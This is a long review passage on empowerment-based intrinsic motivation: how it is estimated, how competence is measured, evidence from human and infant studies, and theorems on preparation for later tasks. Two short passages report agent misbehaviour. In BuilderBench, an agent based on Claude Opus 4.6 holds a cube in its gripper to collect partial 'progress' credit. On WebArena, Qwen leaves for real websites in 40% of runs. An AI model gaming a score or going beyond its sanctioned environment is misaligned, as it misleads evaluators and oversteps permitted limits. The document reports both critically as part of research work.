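Early in training, some agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues describe this as building a house. Their evidence consists of selected episodes, and the agents may have placed some of the tables because doing so uses up wood, which changes the inventory and can make a skill easier to recognise, whether or not the table keeps enemies out.

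### Which parts of the method matter

Ji and colleagues tested SEE's design by changing one part at a time:

| Change | Robot experiments | Craftax-Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Train the two policies in separate episodes | The seeking policy ends up far from the centre, ball or cubes | Few achievements |
| Swap the two ways of collecting the classifier's data | The ant barely moves when all variables count; the ball and cubes results hold up better | Many achievements, but the empowerment estimate collapses |
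| Replace the difference between map positions with a more general network | Worse in both ant settings; the gripper still reaches the cubes | Less stable training and worse behaviour |
| Include the score's second term from the start | Little change | Far fewer achievements and much lower estimates |
| Leave out the second term throughout | Little change | More than 9 achievements, but the estimate is no longer a lower bound |

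Running the policies one after the other in the same episode trains the skill policy in the places the seeking policy reaches. Without this training, its estimates for those places are unreliable, because a skill that works at the starting position may fail elsewhere.

The general network shows how an agent can score well without gaining useful control. It gave higher empowerment estimates for the ant than the standard version, but the ant behaved worse. In AntSoccer, the skills barely moved the ball, and the ant visited only 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares over all of training, compared with 539 under standard SEE. A more flexible classifier can recognise smaller differences between skills, so the agent can score well with skills that differ only in minor ways.

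The agents that unlocked the most achievements in Craftax, shown in the last row of the table, were following a reward that no longer estimated empowerment. The standard version's 7 to 8 achievements still show that seeking empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a large world, but not that a more accurate estimate would produce more of it.

### Which variables count

The two ant experiments use the same arena and body. The main difference is which variables the classifier receives, which Ji and colleagues chose for the agent. When it receives only the ball's variables, the ant plays football instead of standing in the middle of the arena. Both policies still receive all the variables, so the ant can use its legs and position to control the ball.

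Some restriction of this kind is hard to avoid because a bit of control over something trivial counts as much as a bit of control over something useful. In Craftax, Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over them would include skills for damaging one's own health. Mohamed and Rezende had argued that an agent working from images needs no hand-designed choice of variables, since it can take every visible object into account. This is plausible for an agent that sees a small grid, where almost everything visible matters to it, but less so for a robot whose camera also shows shadows and the exact angle of every joint.

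This weakens the claim that SEE has a drive without a task, but only partly. The reward does not specify where the ant should kick the ball or what the Craftax agent should make, so it is far more general than a reward for a particular result. But someone had to know that balls and inventories were worth controlling, and which variables recorded them. The reward is therefore not purely intrinsic by the test that Oudeyer and Kaplan took from Berlyne.

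The choice also helps with the score in Craftax, because 16 of the 22 achievements consist of collecting a material, making a tool or placing something the agent carries. An agent that gains control over its inventory is likely to unlock some of these along the way. The ant with all 42 variables is a better test of a drive without hints, and its seeking policy learned only to walk to the middle and stay there.

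### Learning what to ignore

An agent might learn for itself which variables to ignore. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) argues that agents trained to maximise empowerment already partly do this. Their skill classifier infers the skill label from a starting state and a later state, so it only has to represent information that helps it infer the skill.

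Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish two representations. The *forward* representation describes the starting state and groups states by what the agent can do next. The *backward* representation describes the later state and groups states by how the agent could have got there. Suppose the agent walks up to a door that is randomly locked half the time. The locked and unlocked states have the same backward representation because the same actions lead to both, but their forward representations differ because only the unlocked door lets the agent through.

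They then divide the world into things the agent can control, things it cannot control but that affect what it controls, and things that are irrelevant to control. A traffic light belongs to the second group and a passing cloud to the third. They prove that at least one empowerment-maximising set of skills does not depend on anything in the third group. Observing the cloud doesn't help identify which skill is running, and reacting to it cannot give the agent any new distribution of outcomes over the things that matter. If the policy and classifier also keep no more information than they need, their representations exclude the cloud as well.

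The inverse models used with RIDE can learn to represent things the agent doesn't control, because what they learn depends on how the agent behaved when the data was collected. If a robot's movements partly follow the clouds, an inverse model can use the clouds to predict the robot's actions. An agent that maximises empowerment collects its own data, and it gains no empowerment by following the clouds.

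Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether METRA, a method for learning skills, ignores irrelevant noise. They added random numbers to the observations in a maze and an ant task, and random pixels to images of a kitchen. METRA has no explicit rule for discarding noise, but the representation it learned varied at least about 1,000 times as much with the real variables as with the noise. Making the networks much larger did not change this result in the maze.

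The backward representation may still lose something important. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that it keeps everything relevant to control, but their proof assumes strict conditions. The relevant part of the world must be deterministic, and for any two of its states, the agent must be able to reach either one from some common starting point in the same fixed number of steps.

Using one map for both the starting state and the later state, as METRA and SEE do, also causes a problem. Suppose a path forks towards two identical rooms. The agent can do the same things in both, so their forward representations are the same. Their backward representations should differ, because the agent reaches the rooms by making different choices at the fork. In a small example like this, forcing the backward representations to be the same reduced the empowerment at the fork from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to 0.

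This work offers a way to deal with clouds, but it does not remove the need for the choice that Ji and colleagues made in Craftax, because a measure of control alone is not enough to decide which kinds of control are worth having. For example, an agent can control its hunger by eating or not eating, so a representation that keeps everything controllable will also keep hunger.

### Estimating control from recordings

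SEE needs hundreds of millions of practice steps, which would be impractical for most physical robots. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate potential empowerment from recordings alone. This is difficult because a recording shows what an agent did but contains no skill label for a classifier to recover.

Their method learns 50 skills that it never carries out. For each skill z, it learns the state occupancy p_z, the distribution of future states the skill would produce. This distribution obeys a rule that links each step to the next:

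p_z(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ)·1[s₊ = s] + γ E[p_z(s₊ | s′)].

The first term covers the possibility that the future state is the current one, and the second covers the possibility of reaching it from the next state, s′. Training therefore needs only single steps from the recordings, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. The method can combine steps from different recordings into a path that no recording contains in full.

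The skills learn to make their future states as easy to tell apart as possible. The empowerment estimate is then the average, over skills and the futures they produce, of

log [p_z(s₊ | s) / average of p_z̃(s₊ | s) over all skills z̃].

UpSkill uses the same kind of ratio for tokens. Garg and colleagues add a little noise to the actions. Without this noise, two skills in a predictable world would count as completely different if their paths never touched, even if the paths were only a millimetre apart.

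They also penalise skills for straying from the recorded actions, because the model has no data on what untried actions do. The strength of this penalty affects the empowerment estimates. In one set of recordings, an ant near a ball almost always dribbled it. With a strong penalty, every skill also dribbled the ball, so the skills could not be told apart and the map of estimated empowerment showed a dip at the ball. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the map showed a peak there.

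Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on recordings from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at two junctions and low in dead ends. It dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters, which send the agent to a random exit. In a football recording, estimated empowerment rose as a simulated ant approached the ball, fell as soon as the ant kicked the ball away, and rose again when the ant caught up. It also fell while a robot arm held a cube in the air, because the gripper has to stay closed to hold the cube.

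Four existing estimators that Garg and colleagues adapted to recordings gave much poorer maps. But nobody can calculate the true values in these environments, so the researchers could only judge whether a map looked sensible.

In a more practical test, Garg and colleagues froze the estimator and used it to guide agents' exploration. The agents earned a task reward only when they reached an assigned goal. They also received a bonus based on a network trained to predict the *highest* empowerment anywhere in an episode. If an agent passes through states with empowerments of 1, 3 and 2, the network's target is 3 at all three steps, so the agent has a reason to visit a high-empowerment state, such as a junction, but loses nothing by moving on. Adding each state's own empowerment to the reward could have trapped agents at the junction, since leaving would lower their reward. The weight of the bonus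 falls to zero halfway through training.

They tested the bonus on nine combinations of task and recordings, with five runs each. The agent learned better with the bonus than without it on five: both sets of recordings for moving a cube, two of the three for an ant in a maze, and one of the two for the maze with teleporters. The bonus made little difference on the other four. It also improved results in the cube and maze tasks when they combined it with a reward for novelty.

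Garg and colleagues chose the best of three weights for the bonus on each combination, which gives the bonus a slight advantage over an agent with no bonus to adjust. They chose the novelty reward's weight the same way, so the comparison between the bonus and the novelty reward is fairer.

The bonus did not help in either version of the football task, even though the empowerment maps had clear peaks around the ball. The ant started only about three metres from the ball and had to push it to a particular place. The estimator could direct the ant to the ball but provided no information about which way to push it.

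## Measuring whether an agent is becoming more competent

Research on competence drives often conflates three things: how much intrinsic reward an agent earns, how much it can reliably do, and whether it still seeks to improve. An agent can earn more reward without being able to do anything new, and a very capable agent may have stopped practising. In the football task, the ant's estimated empowerment rose near the ball even though the ant failed to push the ball to the right place, so estimated empowerment alone would not have revealed the failure.

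### Why a rising reward can mean nothing

In skill discovery, the reward can rise without any change in behaviour. In an earlier example, the agent had four perfectly distinct skills, but the reward was only 1.49 bits because the discriminator was uncertain. If the discriminator becomes certain, the reward rises to 2 bits, even though the agent behaves as before.

Discriminator accuracy, the share of states for which the classifier's best guess is right, has the same problem. The ant that only bends its knee and the ant that runs can also both reach 100%, after which further improvement in their skills doesn't change the score. A score in bits has a ceiling too, which rises with the number of skills, from 2 bits for four skills to 5.64 for fifty, so a higher score may only mean that the designer asked for more skills.

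With continuous movements, there may be no ceiling at all. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose next position is its action plus some random noise. If both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ for the action and ν for the noise, the mutual information is

I = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/ν²).

With σ = 1 and ν = 0.1, this is 3.33 bits. Reducing the noise to 0.001 raises it to 9.97 bits, and making the movements ten times as large instead raises it to 6.64 bits. Without noise it is infinite. A simulated robot can therefore gain many bits from tiny, precise differences that nobody cares about, so Ji and colleagues also tracked plain quantities such as the ant's distance from the ball when they tested SEE.

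A low empowerment score can also be misleading. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks all of them equally often, the mutual information between its actions and their effects is only about 0.08 bits. The channel capacity is 1 bit, because the agent could use the odd action half the time. Someone who reported 0.08 bits as the agent's empowerment would conclude that it has almost no control, even though it can choose between two different effects.

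Estimated competence progress is even harder to interpret as a score. A value near zero may mean mastery or a failure to learn, and in a system that uses the absolute value, a high value may mean the agent is forgetting. A graph of progress is therefore weak evidence of ability without the success rates.

### Comparing lower bounds

Most neural methods estimate a lower bound on mutual information. These estimates can rank agents in the wrong order because the bound may fall further below the true value for one agent than for another. For example, an agent whose skills carry 5 bits may score 2.5 bits with a weak estimator, while an agent whose skills carry 3 bits scores 2.8 bits with a better one.

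InfoNCE, a popular estimator that SEE uses, trains a network to pick the true match for each example from a batch of candidates. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), its estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With a batch of 256, the limit is 8 bits, so an agent that improves from 8 bits to 12 will appear to have stopped improving. The same paper examines an estimator without this limit, but its estimates fluctuate widely when the mutual information is high and the batch is small.

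Better estimation methods will not remove the difficulty entirely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Doubling the number of bits one can certify therefore requires roughly squaring the number of samples, for example from a million to a trillion.

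*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (July 2026) found that no estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods, which need little compute, were still the best choice for small, simple problems. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that there is no accepted test for whether a neural estimator has failed. It proposes consistency checks and confidence intervals, which work when a few hidden variables account for the relationship.

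A safer way to compare two agents is to freeze both, collect the same amount of data from each, and train an identical new classifier on each dataset. The results are still lower bounds, but they have the same upper limit.

### Bits of control for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, asked whether a measure of an agent's control could replace a test of its ability. Such a measure requires only records of what the agent saw and did, so people don't have to write tasks and scoring methods as they do for benchmarks.

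EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information the agent's choice of action gives about what it will see later, given what it sees now. Suppose an agent on a login page reaches the administrator's panel in 20% of all runs, but in 60% of the runs where it types a particular password. Reaching the panel then contributes log₂(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.58 bits for that action. EELMA first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then trains two scores, one that uses the action and one that does not, and subtracts the second from the first.

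Song and colleagues checked EELMA's estimates in two text games where they could count the outcomes directly. The games were a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods. The estimates and the counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. When they reworded the descriptions at random, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13.

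In these games, agents with more control also tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and performance fell too.

The results on more realistic tasks were mixed. WebArena is a set of imitation websites where agents carry out errands such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all since superseded. Empowerment correlated with reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, though with only four models. It did not correlate with reward on the shopping site, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder there than getting to the right page. Across all four sites together, the correlation was 0.39.

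An agent can have high empowerment and still do badly at its task. On the imitation Reddit, Qwen did so because it left for real websites in 40% of its runs. It could control where it went, but that control didn't help with the task. On τ-bench, which tests agents as customer-service staff, empowerment rose with model size in the airline tasks (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74). In the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted this as control.

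EELMA was better at picking out important moments. Song and colleagues hid the username and password for a shop's administration page on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, although neither step earned any reward. True mutual information cannot be negative, but EELMA only approximates it and does not guarantee a lower bound.

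Effective empowerment has a deeper problem as a measure of ability. An agent that always takes the one best action in each situation scores zero, because its action in a given situation never varies. EELMA avoids this by collecting runs with many different goals, which make the agent act differently in the same situation. The score therefore depends on the choice of goals, even though the formula doesn't include them.

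### What the agent can reliably do

Another way to find out what an agent can do is to give it tasks, but sensible measures can still disagree. For example, two robots might each be asked to go to every room in a 20-room building 30 times. Robot A wanders everywhere, but it reaches the requested room in time on only 20% of attempts. Robot B never leaves a group of eight rooms, but it reaches any of those on 95% of attempts.

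| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms visited | 20 | 8 |
| Rooms reached on request at least once | almost certainly 20 | 8 |
| Average success over all requests | 20% | 38% |
| Rooms reached on at least 90% of requests | 0 | 8 |

Robot A is ahead on the first two measures and robot B on the last two. Neither ranking is wrong, because the better choice depends on what the robot is for. B is better for delivering the post within those eight rooms, but A might be preferable as material for further learning because it has at least seen the whole building.

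*State coverage*, the number of different states an agent visits, is easy to compute and requires no list of goals. But it doesn't show whether the agent reached those states on purpose. On τ-bench, Song and colleagues found that the variety of states visited had a rank correlation of −0.71 with reward, because the more capable models made fewer different tool calls. Coverage also depends on what counts as a different state. If each new set of joint positions counts, a simulated ant can keep increasing its coverage without going anywhere.

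To measure *success on held-out goals*, the tester picks goals that the agent did not practise and counts how often it achieves them, which requires the agent to act intentionally. The result depends on which goals the tester picks and how close the agent must get for an attempt to count as a success. An average of 50% could come from an agent that always achieves half of the goals or one that achieves every goal half the time. The score also leaves out any skills that the tester didn't think to test.

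An achievement count gives an agent credit for unusual accomplishments, such as making an iron tool in Crafter, that it is unlikely to manage by wandering. An achievement usually counts in full the first time, so one lucky success scores the same as mastery. All achievements also count equally, whether the agent collects a sapling or works through a long chain of prerequisites.

### People and agents in Crafter

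In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) measured several of these qualities separately. They scored each player on five measures: the average share of achievements unlocked per life, the share unlocked at least once, how completely the player worked through easier levels before harder ones (breadth), the most advanced achievement reached (depth), and how much of the map the player visited.

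Lidayan and colleagues analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over, who had up to 20 minutes with a slightly simplified version of the game. Nobody told the players the aim, and the screen showed no score. The researchers also trained agents for a million steps each. Some agents were rewarded for novelty, some for visiting varied states, and some had an ordinary reward for achievements and staying healthy.

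Adults beat both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five measures, and beat the children on all but breadth. The agents rewarded for achievements matched the adults on the average number of achievements per life, but agents needed over 100 times as much play as people to reach similar levels. The people had advantages unrelated to motivation, since 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had already played Minecraft.

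Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from the records of play. *Entropy* was the variety of situations a player had been in. *Information gain* was how much new experience each life provided. *Empowerment* was how much control a single action gave in each situation, summed over all situations and based only on what the player had seen happen. People with more entropy and empowerment had higher achievement scores, but information gain was not consistently related to those scores. A player can gain plenty of information by trying every button everywhere, even if most buttons do nothing.

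Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better guide later. This is plausible, but the way they calculated empowerment may explain part of the pattern. A player's total rises whenever the player discovers that different actions have different results in a new situation, and it rarely falls. The correlations also can't show that people were seeking control, because someone who only wanted an iron pickaxe would gain empowerment while working towards it.

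*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) had earlier compared similar quantities across 26 combinations of agent and game. Its version of empowerment measured how much the agents' actual choices affected the next image. Empowerment correlated less strongly with task reward (0.41) than entropy (0.54) or information gain (0.49) did. All three correlated more strongly with similarity to human players (0.66 for empowerment, 0.89 for entropy and 0.79 for information gain). But the paper measured similarity by how many of the same images the agent and the people had seen, so agents that saw a wide variety of images could be expected to score well.

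Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what the players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often mentioned a goal, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.8. The researchers call this finding preliminary. It fits the idea that competence involves intended outcomes, although children who know what they are doing may simply have more goals to mention.

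### Towers that fall over

In Crafter, a single command makes a tool if the player has the materials, but real building leaves less room for error. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) has 51 tasks in which a simulated robot arm must arrange cubes into a given structure. The agent can practise over many episodes before it succeeds.

Many of the tasks require a step that isn't obvious. One is to build a T, with one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top. If the cubes are all aligned, the T is unstable because each upper cube has too little support. Turning the bottom cube by about 45 degrees solves this, because its diagonal, which is longer than its side, then runs beneath the other two. Another task is to build a leaning tower, which requires temporary scaffolding and counterweights.

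Ghugare and colleagues tested agents based on GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The agents could use ready-made commands for picking up and placing cubes. Agents that kept notes over three episodes succeeded on more than 90% of the easy tasks, which mostly required using those commands in the right order. On the 27 hard tasks, almost every agent scored zero, and the best one solved two. Each agent had only one run per task. Ghugare and colleagues also trained seven reinforcement-learning algorithms from scratch on tasks with up to four cubes, and none of them succeeded once the tasks became more complex.

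The benchmark also records "progress", the share of cubes in the right place. This is not competence progress, and an agent can score well on it with a method that can never work. On the T, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly put a cube where it would fall. It had come close to the right solution, but it then decided that the best possible result was to hold one of the top cubes in the gripper. This put two of the three cubes in place, so it scored two-thirds.

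A BuilderBench score does not show whether an agent learned to solve the tasks by exploring or from solutions in its training data. Ghugare and colleagues expect that future models may have seen such solutions, and they plan to respond with new tasks. The benchmark also does not measure drive, because its tasks specify what to build.

### What people do when nobody is asking

Psychologists have long had to measure motivation separately from ability. Edward Deci's 1971 experiments introduced the *free-choice* measure, which *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico) describes in detail. Participants worked on a puzzle, fitting blocks together to match a picture. Midway through the session, the experimenter told them they could do as they liked and left the room for eight minutes. The room had magazines and more puzzles. Deci measured how many seconds they spent on the puzzles while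 they believed nobody was watching.

Deci ran three sessions with 24 people. Half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session, and nobody was paid in the third. The time people chose to spend on puzzles fell more from the first session to the third in the group that had been paid than in the other group. In another experiment, people who received praise instead of money stayed interested, while the comparison group became less interested. Ryan and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the first result was only marginally significant. The method nevertheless became standard.

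The free-choice measure needs adjusting for babies. From the late 1970s, psychologists gave them toys that posed a small problem and recorded how long they kept trying. Persistence was only moderately related to standard measures of the babies' competence, so neither can replace the other.

Other experiments tested whether babies care about control or only about its results. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking made it move. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In similar studies, babies kept going even when they only glanced at the mobile to check that it had worked. They smiled and cooed when they controlled the movement, but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

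Yiu and colleagues tested older children and adults with three imaginary machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. The first produced the same size of star from every slot, the second produced a star that matched the slot's size, and the third produced a star of random size. Measured as mutual information between slot and star size, choosing a slot gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of control over the second machine. It gives none over the first, whose output size never changes, or the third, whose output size varies regardless of the slot.

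Of the 80 children, aged five to ten, 46% correctly used the second machine with a new extra-small slot to make an extra-small star, as did 81% of the 120 adults. Guessing among the three machines would be correct 33% of the time. In a second study, one machine controlled size but produced random brightness, and another controlled brightness but produced random sizes. When asked which they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size.

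These answers show that people can recognise control, but not that they want it for its own sake, because the controllable machine was also the best tool for the job. The closest thing to Deci's free choice was a question about which of the three machines participants would keep to play with. Among adults, 59% chose the controllable and varied machine for play, compared with 75% for work. Among children, 31% chose it for play, compared with 49% for work, and their choices for play were spread about evenly across the three machines. Yiu and colleagues conclude that children seek out control, but their results suggest that, for play at least, a machine one can't yet predict may be just as attractive.

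### A free-choice test for machines

A similar test for an artificial agent would remove any assigned task, offer several things to practise, and record what the agent does and how its abilities change. An agent with a drive to improve should spend less time on skills it has mastered and give up on those it cannot learn. If the experimenters make its arm heavier or move the furniture, it should go back to the skills that have got worse.

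Some systems pass parts of this test. The 150-gram robot from earlier went back to practising its movements after Kobelrausch and colleagues added weight to it, and CURIOUS returned to lifting cubes when it began to forget how. But a crude rule such as "practise anything below 95%" would produce the same behaviour. One could distinguish this rule from a drive to improve by including a skill at which the agent can never do better than 90%. An agent that seeks improvement should eventually stop practising it, while one that follows the rule would continue forever.

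Many trained agents would fail for a simpler reason. Once training ends, engineers often discard the intrinsic reward and keep the policy fixed. An ant that learned to seek control of a ball will still walk to the ball and kick it, because those actions earned reward in the past. Its behaviour was shaped by a drive, but the drive may no longer be operating. Here is what one would expect in each case:

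| What the experimenters change | Agent whose drive still operates | Agent with only a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after the agent masters a skill | It moves on to something it can still improve | It repeats what it did at the end of training |
| The agent's body becomes heavier | It practises the affected skills until they recover | It performs worse and stays worse |
| The ball is glued to the floor | It tries a few times, then looks for something else to control | It keeps going to the ball |

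The distinction is less clear for agents with a memory. A language-model agent can take notes and change its approach while its weights stay the same, so experimenters should judge it by what it does over a long period rather than by whether its weights change. The BuilderBench agent that settled for two cubes out of three gave up too early because of such notes.

Deci's procedure of paying and then withdrawing the pay would be harder to interpret with an artificial agent. Learning from a task reward for a while shifts an agent's policy towards whatever earned that reward. The agent may neglect other activities when the reward stops, but ordinary learning would explain this without any loss of interest.

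The baby experiments suggest a better control condition. One agent's actions would switch a set of lights on and off, while a second agent would see a recording of the same lights, which its actions couldn't affect. Both would see the same changes, so a preference for novelty or variety should keep them equally active. If only the first agent kept experimenting with its actions, that would be good evidence that it did so because it could control the lights.

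## Whether the drive prepares an agent for later tasks

An agent could pass such a test and still be of little help when given a task. Salge and colleagues hoped that empowerment would help with later tasks, and called this the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis". It holds that empowerment provides a task-independent motivation whose behaviour is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They had some examples in its favour, such as balancing a pole, but they also noted that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to the state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered.

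The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about preparation. After practising without a task, an agent can train its existing policy further on a task, which is called *fine-tuning*. It can also keep its finished skills and use whichever one gets the most reward on the new task, which is a form of *zero-shot* use because the agent does no further training. Or it can wait somewhere with many options until it finds out what to do. A drive may prepare an agent well for one of these but not for another.

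### The best start against the worst task

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* what skill discovery is optimal for. They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time it spends in each state. In a world with three states, a policy that spends 50% of its time in state 1, 30% in state 2 and 20% in state 3 is the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the states give rewards of 10, 0 and 5, the policy's average reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. The points an agent can reach form a solid with flat faces, and a weighted sum like this average always has its highest value at a corner. So for every reward that depends only on the state, some corner is a best policy.

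Skills that maximise mutual information also sit at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward, but there are far too few skills to cover all the corners. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences, a world with |S| states yields at most |S| different skills, because the skills must all be equally far from their average and each new one adds a condition that the average has to satisfy. With |A| actions, there can be up to |A|^|S| corners. A five-by-five grid with five actions gives at most 25 skills, compared with up to 3 × 10¹⁷ corners. Asking for more skills only produces duplicates, so an agent that picks the best of its skills will fall short of the best policy on many tasks.

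Their positive result concerns the average of the skills. Suppose the agent starts with occupancy ρ, and an opponent then chooses the reward that makes life hardest for it. The agent moves to a new occupancy ρ* and pays

(best possible reward − reward under ρ*) + D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The bracketed term is the reward the agent misses, and the last term is a penalty for changing its behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the starting point with the lowest worst-case total of these terms is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information. The agent can produce this average by picking one of those skills at random.

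In the hiker's case, if we count only the final village, the average gives each of the eight villages a probability of 1/8. If the stakes are so high that only one village will do, switching entirely to it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whichever village it is. Suppose the hiker had instead started by choosing a favourite village half the time and splitting the other half equally among the remaining seven. Switching entirely to the favourite would take only 1 bit, but switching to any other village would take log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, and the opponent would pick one of those seven.

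This result supports fine-tuning more than picking a finished skill, but the theorem's fine-tuning is unlike what engineers do. The theorem lets the agent directly change the proportion of time it spends in each state. A real agent adjusts network weights and has to explore to find out how this changes which states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic. The theorem also measures performance on the worst possible task, while most people would settle for an agent that does well on likely tasks.

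### A guarantee for picking a finished skill

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved a result about picking a skill and about average tasks, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. For a world with finitely many states,

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8.

Here, s is the state where the agent starts, Z is the skill label, and S₊ is a future state drawn from the skill's occupancy. The mutual information I is the effective empowerment of the set of skills, measured in nats. J(s) is the average reward of an agent that sees the rewards before picking the skill that earns the most. The divisor c√(2π) is about 2.

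Each state gets a random reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. If the tasks favour no state over another, the variance equals the number of states. Scaling the variance this way keeps the result from depending on how finely the world is divided into states. If we split each village into an east and a west half, a hiker who spends time in both would collect an average of two draws, which is usually closer to 0 than a single draw. Doubling the variance along with the number of states offsets this.

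With eight villages, the mutual information is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 1.03. The true value is about 4.03, the expected maximum of eight draws with a variance of 8. A hiker who must choose a trail before learning the rewards gets 0 on average. With two villages, the guarantee is 0.34 and the true value is 0.80. The guarantee is above zero but well below the true value, and the gap widens as the number of options grows.

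The proof starts from the fact that picking the best skill is at least as good as choosing between one particular skill and a random one. That choice is worth more the further the particular skill's occupancy is from the skills' average, because the rewards of the two options then differ more. Mutual information can be large only if the skills' occupancies are far from that average.

Modirshanechi and colleagues give bounds that are easier to interpret for tasks of reaching a place. Suppose there are eight places, each equally likely to be the goal, and the agent has to be at the goal at a fixed time. An agent that ignores the goal succeeds an eighth of the time. If the goal carries 2 bits of information about where the agent ends up, their bound implies that the agent succeeds at least half the time. This assumes that the agent is never better at reaching a place when aiming for a different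 one.

However, the information has to be about something that matters for later tasks. Suppose eight trails lead down the mountain to the same car park. An observer who watches the whole walk can always tell which trail the hiker took, so skills trained to have recognisable *paths* would get a perfect score of 3 bits but give the hiker no control over where the walk ends. Modirshanechi and colleagues add that a larger set of skills may not help if the extra ones are rarely the right choice for any goal, and suggest checking how evenly later tasks use the skills.

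### Where more control is worse preparation

A state with more empowerment can be a worse place to wait for a task, despite the lower bound on J. Ji and colleagues show this with the two states described earlier, one with two options that always work (1 bit of empowerment) and one with three options that work 77% of the time (0.57 bits). In their set-up, picking the best skill earns an average of about 0.80 in the first state and 0.95 in the second, so an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the state where it earns less.

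These numbers depend on how the rewards are scaled. The rewards have a variance of 2 with two targets and 3 with three. If the variance is 1 in both cases, the two reliable options earn slightly more than the three, 0.56 to 0.55. But the example holds again if the three options work 80% of the time, when they have 0.66 bits of empowerment and earn 0.59.

Information and reward give different results here because mistakes reduce them by different amounts. Compared with three options that always work, the options that work 77% of the time yield almost two-thirds less information but only 35% less reward. An agent that ends up in the wrong place still receives the reward there, and a third target adds another chance of a high reward nearby.

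In continuous worlds, an agent's empowerment can grow without limit and still barely help it with later tasks. In Ji and colleagues' construction, a robot that can put a cup down on any of 1,024 distinct points inside a circle with a radius of one millimetre has γ log₂ 1,024 bits of empowerment, which is 9.5 bits with a discount factor γ of 0.95. With about a million points the figure is 19 bits, and with a continuum of points it is infinite. But if the reward changes smoothly, by at most 1 per metre, the discounted rewards for any two points differ by at most 0.0019, so the robot's choice hardly matters. The ant with the twitching knee is a similar case, but the theorem shows that even an unlimited increase in control may not help.

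Their last counterexample concerns tasks whose rewards depend on some features of the outcome and not others. An agent might learn to send a ball to any of 1,000 spots on a pitch. If the reward in every later task depends only on the colour of the ball, all of these skills earn the same reward and the practice was wasted. Ji and colleagues prove that the guarantee shrinks in proportion to √λ, where λ is the variance of the rewards along the feature of the outcome that affects them least. If even one feature has no effect on the reward in any task, λ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

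That condition is hard to satisfy in practice. If the reward for every state is drawn independently, two nearly identical positions of a cup have unrelated rewards, and the angle of a robot's elbow matters as much as whether the robot has fallen over. Almost nobody sets tasks like that, so Ji and colleagues seem right to describe their theorem as a partial answer to the hypothesis of Salge and colleagues.

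### The benchmark of 2021

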